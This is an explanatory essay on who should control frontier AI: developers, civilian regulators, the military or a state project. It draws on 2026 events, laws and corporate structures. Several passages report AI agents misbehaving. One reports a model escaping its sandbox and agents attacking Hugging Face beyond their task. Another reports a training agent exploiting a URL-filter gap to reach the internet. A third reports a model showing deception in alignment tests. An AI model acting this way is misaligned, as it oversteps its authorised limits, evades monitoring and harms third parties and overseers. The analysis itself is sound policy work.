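# Military integration and civilian oversight as long-run ways of governing frontier AI

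## What there is to control, and who could control it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Private companies do nearly all of that work. Those that train the models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are known as developers. Governments buy from developers, test some of their models and increasingly want a say in what developers do. Lasting control of the technology could rest with the developers, with civilian authorities acting under public law, with the military and intelligence agencies, or with a closed state-run project.

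According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, general-purpose AI systems learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, from summarising text to writing computer code. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside a network whenever the network makes mistakes. Those strengths, stored as numbers, are the model weights. The weights are the most literal thing to control, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Lawmakers need a more precise threshold than "most capable". California's Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier developers reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later retraining.

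Few organisations can build a leading system from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars by the safety report's estimate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 95 notable models for 2025, of which companies produced 87 and universities one. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", so the number of frontier developers is smaller still. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Users* (2026), believes that five American developers have the most computing power: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

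Offices, laboratories, criminal gangs and armies use the same models because nobody trains a model for only one of them. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help an engineer fix it or an intruder break in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic at first withheld its model Mythos from the general public for such reasons and gave it to selected companies that maintain critical software. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was meanwhile using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. It is hard to write a rule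 for one of these groups of users that does not affect the others.

How much control is possible over a model depends largely on how it is released. The most common form in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 models in Stanford's count, was an API, a connection through which customers send requests to a model that stays on machines under the developer's control. The developer can still cut off a customer, change the model or shut it down. A developer that publishes the weights loses these powers. Nobody can recall the weights, and users can strip out the safeguards more easily and run the model unmonitored. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported, on its page *Leading AI companies*, that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capability by six to seven months. If that gap holds, keeping a dangerous hacking skill behind an API delays its spread by about half a year, unless the same authority can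 also control the developers who publish their weights.

### Six decision rights

People who argue about "nationalising" AI often have quite different things in mind. The Cairo Review suggests replacing the word with more precise questions about custody of the model, authority over its release, control of access and ultimate decision rights. Decision rights, as the term applies here, are the powers to decide what happens to a model, and six of them cover most of what the parties fight over:

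- The right to train: whether to start a training run, how large to make it and what to aim for. Anyone who can withhold the chips has a share in this right, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.
- The right to release: whether the model leaves the company at all, when, and as a service or as published weights.
- The right to choose who gets access, which may be everyone, a few trusted firms or one government. Access can come long before release. Senate Bill 53, for instance, does not count it as deployment when a developer hands a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation.
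- The right to set permitted uses, meaning what people with access may do with the model. The dispute of early 2026 between Anthropic and the US defence department over military use of its model Claude was about this right.
- The right to modify or withdraw: whether to retrain the model, add or remove safeguards, or switch it off, perhaps after others have come to depend on it.
- The right to own: who holds the shares, takes the profit and can sell.

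Each of the first five can be split again. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) observed that many organisations have one set of people start and carry out decisions and another approve and monitor them. They were explaining how organisations protect those who bear the financial risk, but the distinction applies well here too. A regulator that can refuse a release has taken over approval but not the engineering, which it would be unable to do itself. A state laboratory would control both the engineering and the approval.

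Ownership belongs on the list, but knowing who owns a company is a poor guide to who controls the other five items, as two American deals from 2025 show. When the US government put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel, it received 9.9% of the company but no board seat, governance rights or right to information. It also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters that go to shareholders. The government got far more power over US Steel with a much smaller stake. The Japanese company Nippon Steel paid nearly $15 billion for US Steel and made it a wholly owned subsidiary, but only after granting Washington a "golden share", which S&P Global (2025) describes as a single preferred share. According to Butler (2025), in *US Steel buyout gives Trump a new power*, the company now needs written consent from President Trump or his designee to cut its promised investment, move its headquarters,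 close or idle plants, shift jobs abroad or buy American competitors. In November 2025 Trump (2025) used the share to put a Commerce Department lawyer on the board and gave the consent powers to one of that department's under secretaries.

Frontier AI has its own version of the split, in the hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from a rival, xAI, as part of a deal that Epoch AI puts at up to $15 billion a year in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Owning the machines may give a company some leverage, but it does not give xAI control of Claude. The Cairo Review expects the big cloud companies to become something like regulators, since the models run on their equipment and they may be the first to notice trouble.

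A public stake in a developer, if it followed the Intel pattern, would therefore not change who makes decisions about training and release. A government could acquire most of the other rights without buying a share. This is usually called soft nationalisation, meaning growing state control over private developers with no transfer of ownership. The Cairo Review expects it to come in stages in the United States. The state would first ask to see what developers are doing, through reports and evaluations. It would then attach conditions to training runs, access and some releases. After that, it would draw the companies into classified work and give them priority for chips and power. The first stage gives the state information but no decision rights, though an official who knows a model is coming is much better placed to ask for a delay.

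### Four arrangements

Developer self-restraint is governance by rules that developers write for themselves and can change. Its defenders start from the premise that the company that trained a model usually understands the model's capabilities and training better than anyone downstream. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) calls this a serious intuition.

Under civilian oversight, non-military public bodies, legislatures and courts supervise developers and make decisions that developers must follow. Senate Bill 53 is a modest example. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to a state emergency office, but it does not let anyone forbid a release. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, so it mostly does not cover military uses of a model.

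Under security and military integration, developers stay privately owned, but defence and intelligence agencies become their major customers, evaluators and protectors, and gain decision rights as they do. For example, a contract may contain an "all lawful uses" term, which lets the military customer use the model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's own limits would rule it out.

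In the last arrangement, closed state control, the state directs frontier development in secret, though it need not own the companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partial version of this, an American-led public-private partnership. Private developers would either join the partnership or limit themselves to smaller models and to building on what it produced, and the number of frontier projects would fall from perhaps four to perhaps one. The proposal would concentrate development but does not depend on secrecy. However, a government that already had all frontier developers in one project could easily add secrecy.

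In pure form, the four distribute the six rights like this:

| Decision right | Developer self-restraint | Civilian oversight | Security and military integration | Closed state control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Developer | Developer, within legal limits | Developer; defence money and secure sites steer the work | State |
| Release | Developer | Developer proposes; a public body can refuse, and courts can review the refusal | Developer, after agencies test the model; they can hold it back | State, usually with no general release |
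| Choose who gets access | Developer | Developer, under published rules | Developer and agencies together; the military comes first | State |
| Set permitted uses | Developer, for every customer | Legislature sets the limits; developer may add stricter ones | For military users, the law and the military's own rules; for everyone else, the developer | State |
| Modify or withdraw | Developer | Developer; a regulator can order either | Developer, but military customers can insist on keeping their version | State |
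| Own | Private shareholders | Private shareholders | Private shareholders | State or private shareholders |

The bottom row barely changes, which is another reason to be wary of debates that focus on ownership. The row on permitted uses changes the most.

No country matches any column exactly. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) starts from the claim that frontier AI has no single centre of control, and looks at sources of leverage the table omits, including pension funds and the other big investors behind the laboratories. A country can also combine columns. Its legislature could license the release of models to the public while its defence department negotiated its own terms for classified use, so that each controlled a different row of the table.

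### Three meanings of "civilian"

Much of the argument over these arrangements uses the word "civilian", which has three meanings here. In civilian command of the military, elected politicians and their appointees give the armed forces orders. In civilian oversight, a public agency outside the military supervises an industry, as aviation regulators do with airlines. Sometimes "civilian" means private, as when a company outside the military runs its own affairs.

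The US defence department goes by several names, which adds to the confusion. It is called "the Pentagon", after its headquarters, and also the "Department of War". A September 2025 executive order, *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), introduced the latter as a secondary title but left the statutory name, Department of Defense, in force. Only Congress can change the legal name, and neither chamber had passed a bill to do so when USAFacts examined the question in *Department of Defense or Department of War*.

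Under the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the NSA determines which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those above a classified threshold of cyber capability. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In *Mission & Combat Support*, it describes itself as part of the Department of War and a combat support agency. Its director is always a military officer of three stars or more, with a civilian deputy, according to Annenberg Classroom's *National Security Agency*.

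The order puts frontier AI under civilian command, because the director answers to a civilian Secretary of War, who answers to a civilian president. But people who ask for civilian oversight generally want a published rule, a chance to object to it and a record that a judge can read, and civilian command supplies none of these. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the determination does not rest with a civilian regulator or standards agency such as the Department of Commerce, and expects the process to work as a classified intelligence function, without public rulemaking. Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), draws the same contrast with Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Unlike a standards institute, the NSA also has its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into networks.

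On paper, the White House order leaves the right to release a model with the company, which is civilian only in the sense of being private. Critics who say that the military now decides which models the public may have are making the opposite mistake. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Developers who volunteer give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. The director must consult officials outside the defence department, including the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency.

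The same ambiguity in the word "civilian" affects arguments about companies that refuse military work. A supporter can call a developer's refusal a civilian check on the armed forces, while an opponent can call it an affront to civilian control, since nobody elected the developer. Both can be right without answering each other, because the supporter uses "civilian" to mean a private company and the opponent uses it to mean civilian command of the armed forces.

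## The case for leaving control with the developers

Developer self-restraint is appealing in large part because developers know their own models well. They have watched a model develop, they hold its test records, and for weeks or months they may be the only people who know it exists. If someone has to decide quickly whether a strange result is a fluke or a reason to stop a training run, it should be someone who can read the logs that same day.

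Karnofsky (2024), who later joined Anthropic, accepted in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that risk management is less mature in AI than in an industry like nuclear power, and that research alone might need decades to close the gap. He argued that regulation introduced too early could be badly conceived, and that companies could instead publish rough commitments, find out where these fall short and revise them, much as they do with their products.

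Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar point about speed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He notes that in four years, models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. A definition of a dangerous model that a legislature starts drafting today may be out of date before it becomes law. By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that companies should voluntarily set common standards while the laws are still on their way, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

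Developers can also refuse uses of AI that a government would allow itself. Because a state writes the laws that govern its own use of AI, a supplier that sets its own limits, as Anthropic did for military use of Claude, is one of the few parties that can refuse in advance. A refusal has less effect if the government can get the same capability from another developer.

Amodei calls the wider strategy a "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits and customers come to expect it, and rivals copy it to avoid losing them. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei describes asking new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in it (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, as thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The strategy does seem to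 work sometimes. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and California and New York later put the idea into law (thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI soon made the same promise.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Companies' frameworks differ in their details but follow much the same sequence of steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is one example.

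The company first describes a capability threshold, a level of skill in a dangerous field at which its ordinary precautions would not be enough. OpenAI uses two, called High and Critical. Staff then test whether the model has reached one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists commitments on when and how often to test, and on drawing out a model's full ability. A test that fails to draw out that ability would make the model look safer than it is.

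If the model reaches High, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. If it reaches Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, because a model that can break into networks could do so from inside the company. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. Management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

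OpenAI came close to the top of this scale in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability. The company has since added more steps. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from sandboxes (sealed test environments) to use by OpenAI's own staff, and another before public release. The company also wants structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) continues. Ideally this would amount to a "safety case", an argument from evidence about the risk. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats that standard as an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

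The sequence depends on judgement throughout, starting with what counts as sufficient. This became an issue for Anthropic in November, when METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra compared the findings with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was accelerating the work but found it hard to say by how much. Anthropic runs the framework itself, so only Anthropic can decide whether it has crossed the threshold.

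Some of OpenAI's safety commitments are also legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. A separate document, the Preparedness Framework, sets out the company's own approach, including practices that go further than the law. Those practices are voluntary, so the company can drop them.

### Who can overrule the management

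A framework depends on people who can make management follow it. OpenAI's board tried to exercise that power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Under the company's structure, its directors had no duty to increase profits, so on paper they could dismiss him whatever investors thought. Altman returned five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity. Two of the three directors who had dismissed Altman resigned.

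Anthropic told its worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there. Its structure, which it set out in full before listing its shares in November 2026, has five classes of stock. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes them as follows:

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board; generally no other votes |
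| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general shareholder matters, including the other board seats |
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

The trust is meant to have five independent trustees with no financial stake in the company. They cannot dismiss Amodei, but they can replace the directors who can. The founders' single share decides most other votes, and the founders choose how to use it by majority, with one vote each. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* calculates that all the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the vote. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the founders' power does not depend on how much stock they own, so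 they can honour their pledge to give away 80% of their equity without losing control.

Parts of this can change. The founders' majority lasts only as long as their special share. Once most of them have left and the share is gone, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. The trust's power has no end date, but its terms can be amended. KSL adds that Anthropic has planned for a time when the trust's share no longer exists, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to respect the company's public-benefit purpose, which Delaware law requires them to balance against investors' returns.

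The structure should protect Anthropic's leaders from shareholders who want a faster release. It does not require them to be careful, and it leaves the content of the safety policy to the company. It also would not have helped much against the pressure that defeated OpenAI's board, which came mainly from people threatening to take their money and labour elsewhere, not from formal votes. The structure's independence is also only partial. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and need not have an independent nominating committee. Its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee.

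### The pauses of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, critics could fairly say that no leading developer had given up much for the sake of its framework. In July an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, and AI agents went beyond their assigned task by carrying out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the slowdown on 18 August. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

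A second incident followed on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it looked for another way, found a gap in the filter that handles internet addresses, and used it to reach the public internet. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system for further holes by attacking it. The pause ended on 1 October. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the company also gave up on training that model, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour.

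This incident is about the best evidence for leaving control with the developers. The fault lay deep in one company's training system, and a regulator would probably not have found it, let alone stopped the work as fast. But the incident also showed that OpenAI's safety case was wrong. It had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

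OpenAI also held back a finished product. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision must have hurt OpenAI's business, but the damage was limited because the company released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol at about the same time, pitching its performance as close to Astra's, and followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

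Anthropic's main step was a delay that no incident had prompted. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff moved to safety work, with more than 100 to follow, and that Amodei presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

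Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued during the six-week delay, as did work at other developers, so delaying one training run did not give the world six weeks of extra time.

Outsiders also have little way to check Anthropic's account of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to go on. The article does give one reason to believe that the schedule slipped. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share-offering documents, where a false statement carries legal risk.

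### The White House Accord

Each of those decisions belonged to a single company. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is closer to a common standard. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

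The signatories accepted four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, paying particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to models that hack systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

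The Accord set no dates, but the companies' deadlines came from a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The task force's chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, so even this voluntary scheme partly involves the intelligence side of government.

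The Accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". The developers keep all six decision rights. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government appoints no auditor and prescribes no testing method. A company that hires its own auditor could presumably replace it the following year.

The commitments may gain some legal force indirectly. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that a signatory that fails to keep them could face claims over deceptive practices or, if publicly traded, action by the Securities and Exchange Commission for misleading investors. Contracts could copy the four layers, and courts could come to treat those layers as the ordinary standard of care, even for companies that never signed. None of these routes lets anyone block a release in advance.

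The Accord may matter more for what it allows than for what it requires. In September Amodei had called some forms of coordination between companies "legally challenging" without government support, and rivals who agree to slow down together can look like a cartel. The post *AI #188* by thezvi treats the Accord as a go-ahead for the laboratories to meet and agree on safety standards. If that is right, the Accord removes one obstacle to the race to the top, though no company has to take part.

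### Competition, revisions and resignations

Competition is the objection that developers take most seriously. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced that commitment with published goals on which Anthropic grades itself. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts this reasoning and finds it all the more worrying, because the most safety-focused company in the industry acted sensibly and still dropped its commitment to pause.

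OpenAI's slowdown in August illustrates the problem, because it coincided with a push by Meta to go faster, a contrast PYMNTS drew in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Developers usually respond by asking for others to slow down too. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves, as The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

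But both companies then slowed down on their own, which we would not expect from a strict version of the competition argument. This may be partly because they had room to slow down without losing their lead. In September, Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* described a frontier dominated by OpenAI and Anthropic, with the others unlikely to catch up. A developer with a comfortable lead can give up some of it for safety, but it is much less clear that one with a rival a few weeks behind would do the same.

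A separate difficulty is that whoever writes a rule can rewrite it, as Anthropic has done with its policy. Karnofsky defended version 3.0 by arguing that specific commitments had been a mistake in the first place, which fits his 2024 view that companies should revise early and often. Frequent revision helps a company learn how to manage a risk, but it is a problem for anyone who has to rely on the policy. thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on, which will make later agreements harder to reach. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. Anthropic indicated at about that time that it might go further, and its November measures were more specific, though it described them as experimental.

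Outside evaluators could help most with verification, but so far they work on the companies' terms. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which McCandlish said was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes METR's access as a matter of company policy, well short of the independence of bank examiners. The secrecy may be reasonable from Anthropic's point of view, but it means that competition weakens the checks on a developer as well as the developer's resolve. In June 2025 Amodei argued for a transparency law partly because companies' incentive to disclose might change as models grew more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO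 says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

Some of the people who knew the most about the developers' work have resigned. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned in a post that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The post spread well beyond the industry; in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun mentions that the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers posted about it. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports that reply at least in part. On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety,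 leave frontier AI companies*.

Bengio's appeal bears directly on the race to the top, which depends on careful people choosing the more careful employer. Jan Leike did that in 2024, when he left OpenAI for Anthropic, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman conceded that OpenAI had a lot more to do. If Coxon is right about both companies, careful people have no better employer to move to and can apply that pressure only by leaving the field. But the people most likely to heed Bengio are also the most likely to notice a gap in a filter and insist on stopping a run, so their departure would leave a framework that relies on judgement at every step to those who worry least.

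Amodei does not ask the public to rely on such people indefinitely. He concedes in his November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. The essay also gives some idea of how far a developer will go alone. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, while Amodei wants a law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

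## The case for civilian oversight under public law

The case for civilian oversight starts with people and companies whom a developer's decision to train or release a model can put at risk, even though they never signed a contract with the developer. They cannot protect themselves by taking their money or labour elsewhere. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face had had no say in the safety framework that should have stopped them.

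Public law would give outsiders some standing to contest decisions about frontier AI. A legislature publishes the rule before anyone has to follow it, the officials who apply it must give reasons, and a court can overturn their decisions. If the rule turns out badly, voters can replace the people who wrote it. Developers publish rules too, but when an outside evaluator thought Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, the evaluator had nobody to appeal to. Security agencies act under legal authority, but outsiders cannot contest a classified threshold like the NSA's.

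The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the democratic version of the argument in November when he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This part of the case is weaker than the rest because most people who use American models, or suffer from their misuse, have no vote in Washington, Sacramento, Brussels or London.

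### What the European Union can compel

The EU's AI Act goes further than any American or British law. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. These risks include cyber offence, loss of control and chemical or biological incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, these providers' duties also include testing by outside experts and monitoring after release.

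These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how the office's powers escalate. The office can first demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model, bring in independent experts and require access, including to source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum would be more than €9 billion. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. It can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

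The Commission therefore shares in the right to modify or withdraw a model, but not in the right to train one, and nobody needs its permission to release one.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. By early November the office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about their escaped agents. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps within the month. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that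 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies two days later.

Those proceedings would test whether the Act covers models that are not yet on the market. Some lawyers think it does not, and the agents that broke out over the summer were running in tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If a court rejected that reading, the Commission would have power over finished products but very little over the training and testing in which this year's incidents began.

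Under the EU AI Act, an engineer at a frontier developer can report a breach anonymously, and a company that builds products on someone else's model can complain about that model's provider. An ordinary citizen can do neither, because the general complaints tool does not cover model providers' duties, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains.

### California and the testing institutes

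California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must follow their published safety frameworks and send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This last duty applies before a model is released, which puts California ahead of the EU on this point. Developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But the law defines an incident narrowly. An escaped agent that hacked another company would probably count only if somebody was hurt, or if the model had deceived its developer and clearly raised the risk of catastrophe by doing so. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for OpenAI or Anthropic, and no state official can demand to test a model.

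Two national institutes test models, but only with the developers' cooperation. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Trump administration's new name for the Biden-era AI Safety Institute (Pyzyk 2026, *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*). It is part of the Commerce Department's standards institute and has no statute of its own, though a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office would formally establish it.

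The UK AI Security Institute is in a similar position. Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which is about as much as he can do without a new law. The institute's advice does influence the government. On 30 November Burnham cited a letter in which it warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

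| Power | EU AI Office | California | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Yes, in reports that the law specifies | No | No |
| Test a model without the developer's consent | Yes | No | No | No |
| Order a fix or a withdrawal | Yes | No | No | No |
| Penalise a breach | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation | No | No |
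| Refuse a release in advance | No | No | No | No |

### Proposals for stronger powers

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would add the power in the bottom row. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill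 to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

With penalties like these, the definition of superintelligence has to be clear, but the sponsors have described it in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. The first wording could plausibly cover models already on sale, while the second is less likely to. A developer would need to know which one applied before starting a training run, and much of the value of public law is that it can provide this certainty.

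The sponsors also overstate their complaint about the companies. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office on 3 September, accuses OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of taking no meaningful steps to back up their promises to pause, but OpenAI had announced its slowdown two weeks earlier. A fairer complaint would have been that no law required OpenAI to slow down or prevented it from speeding up again.

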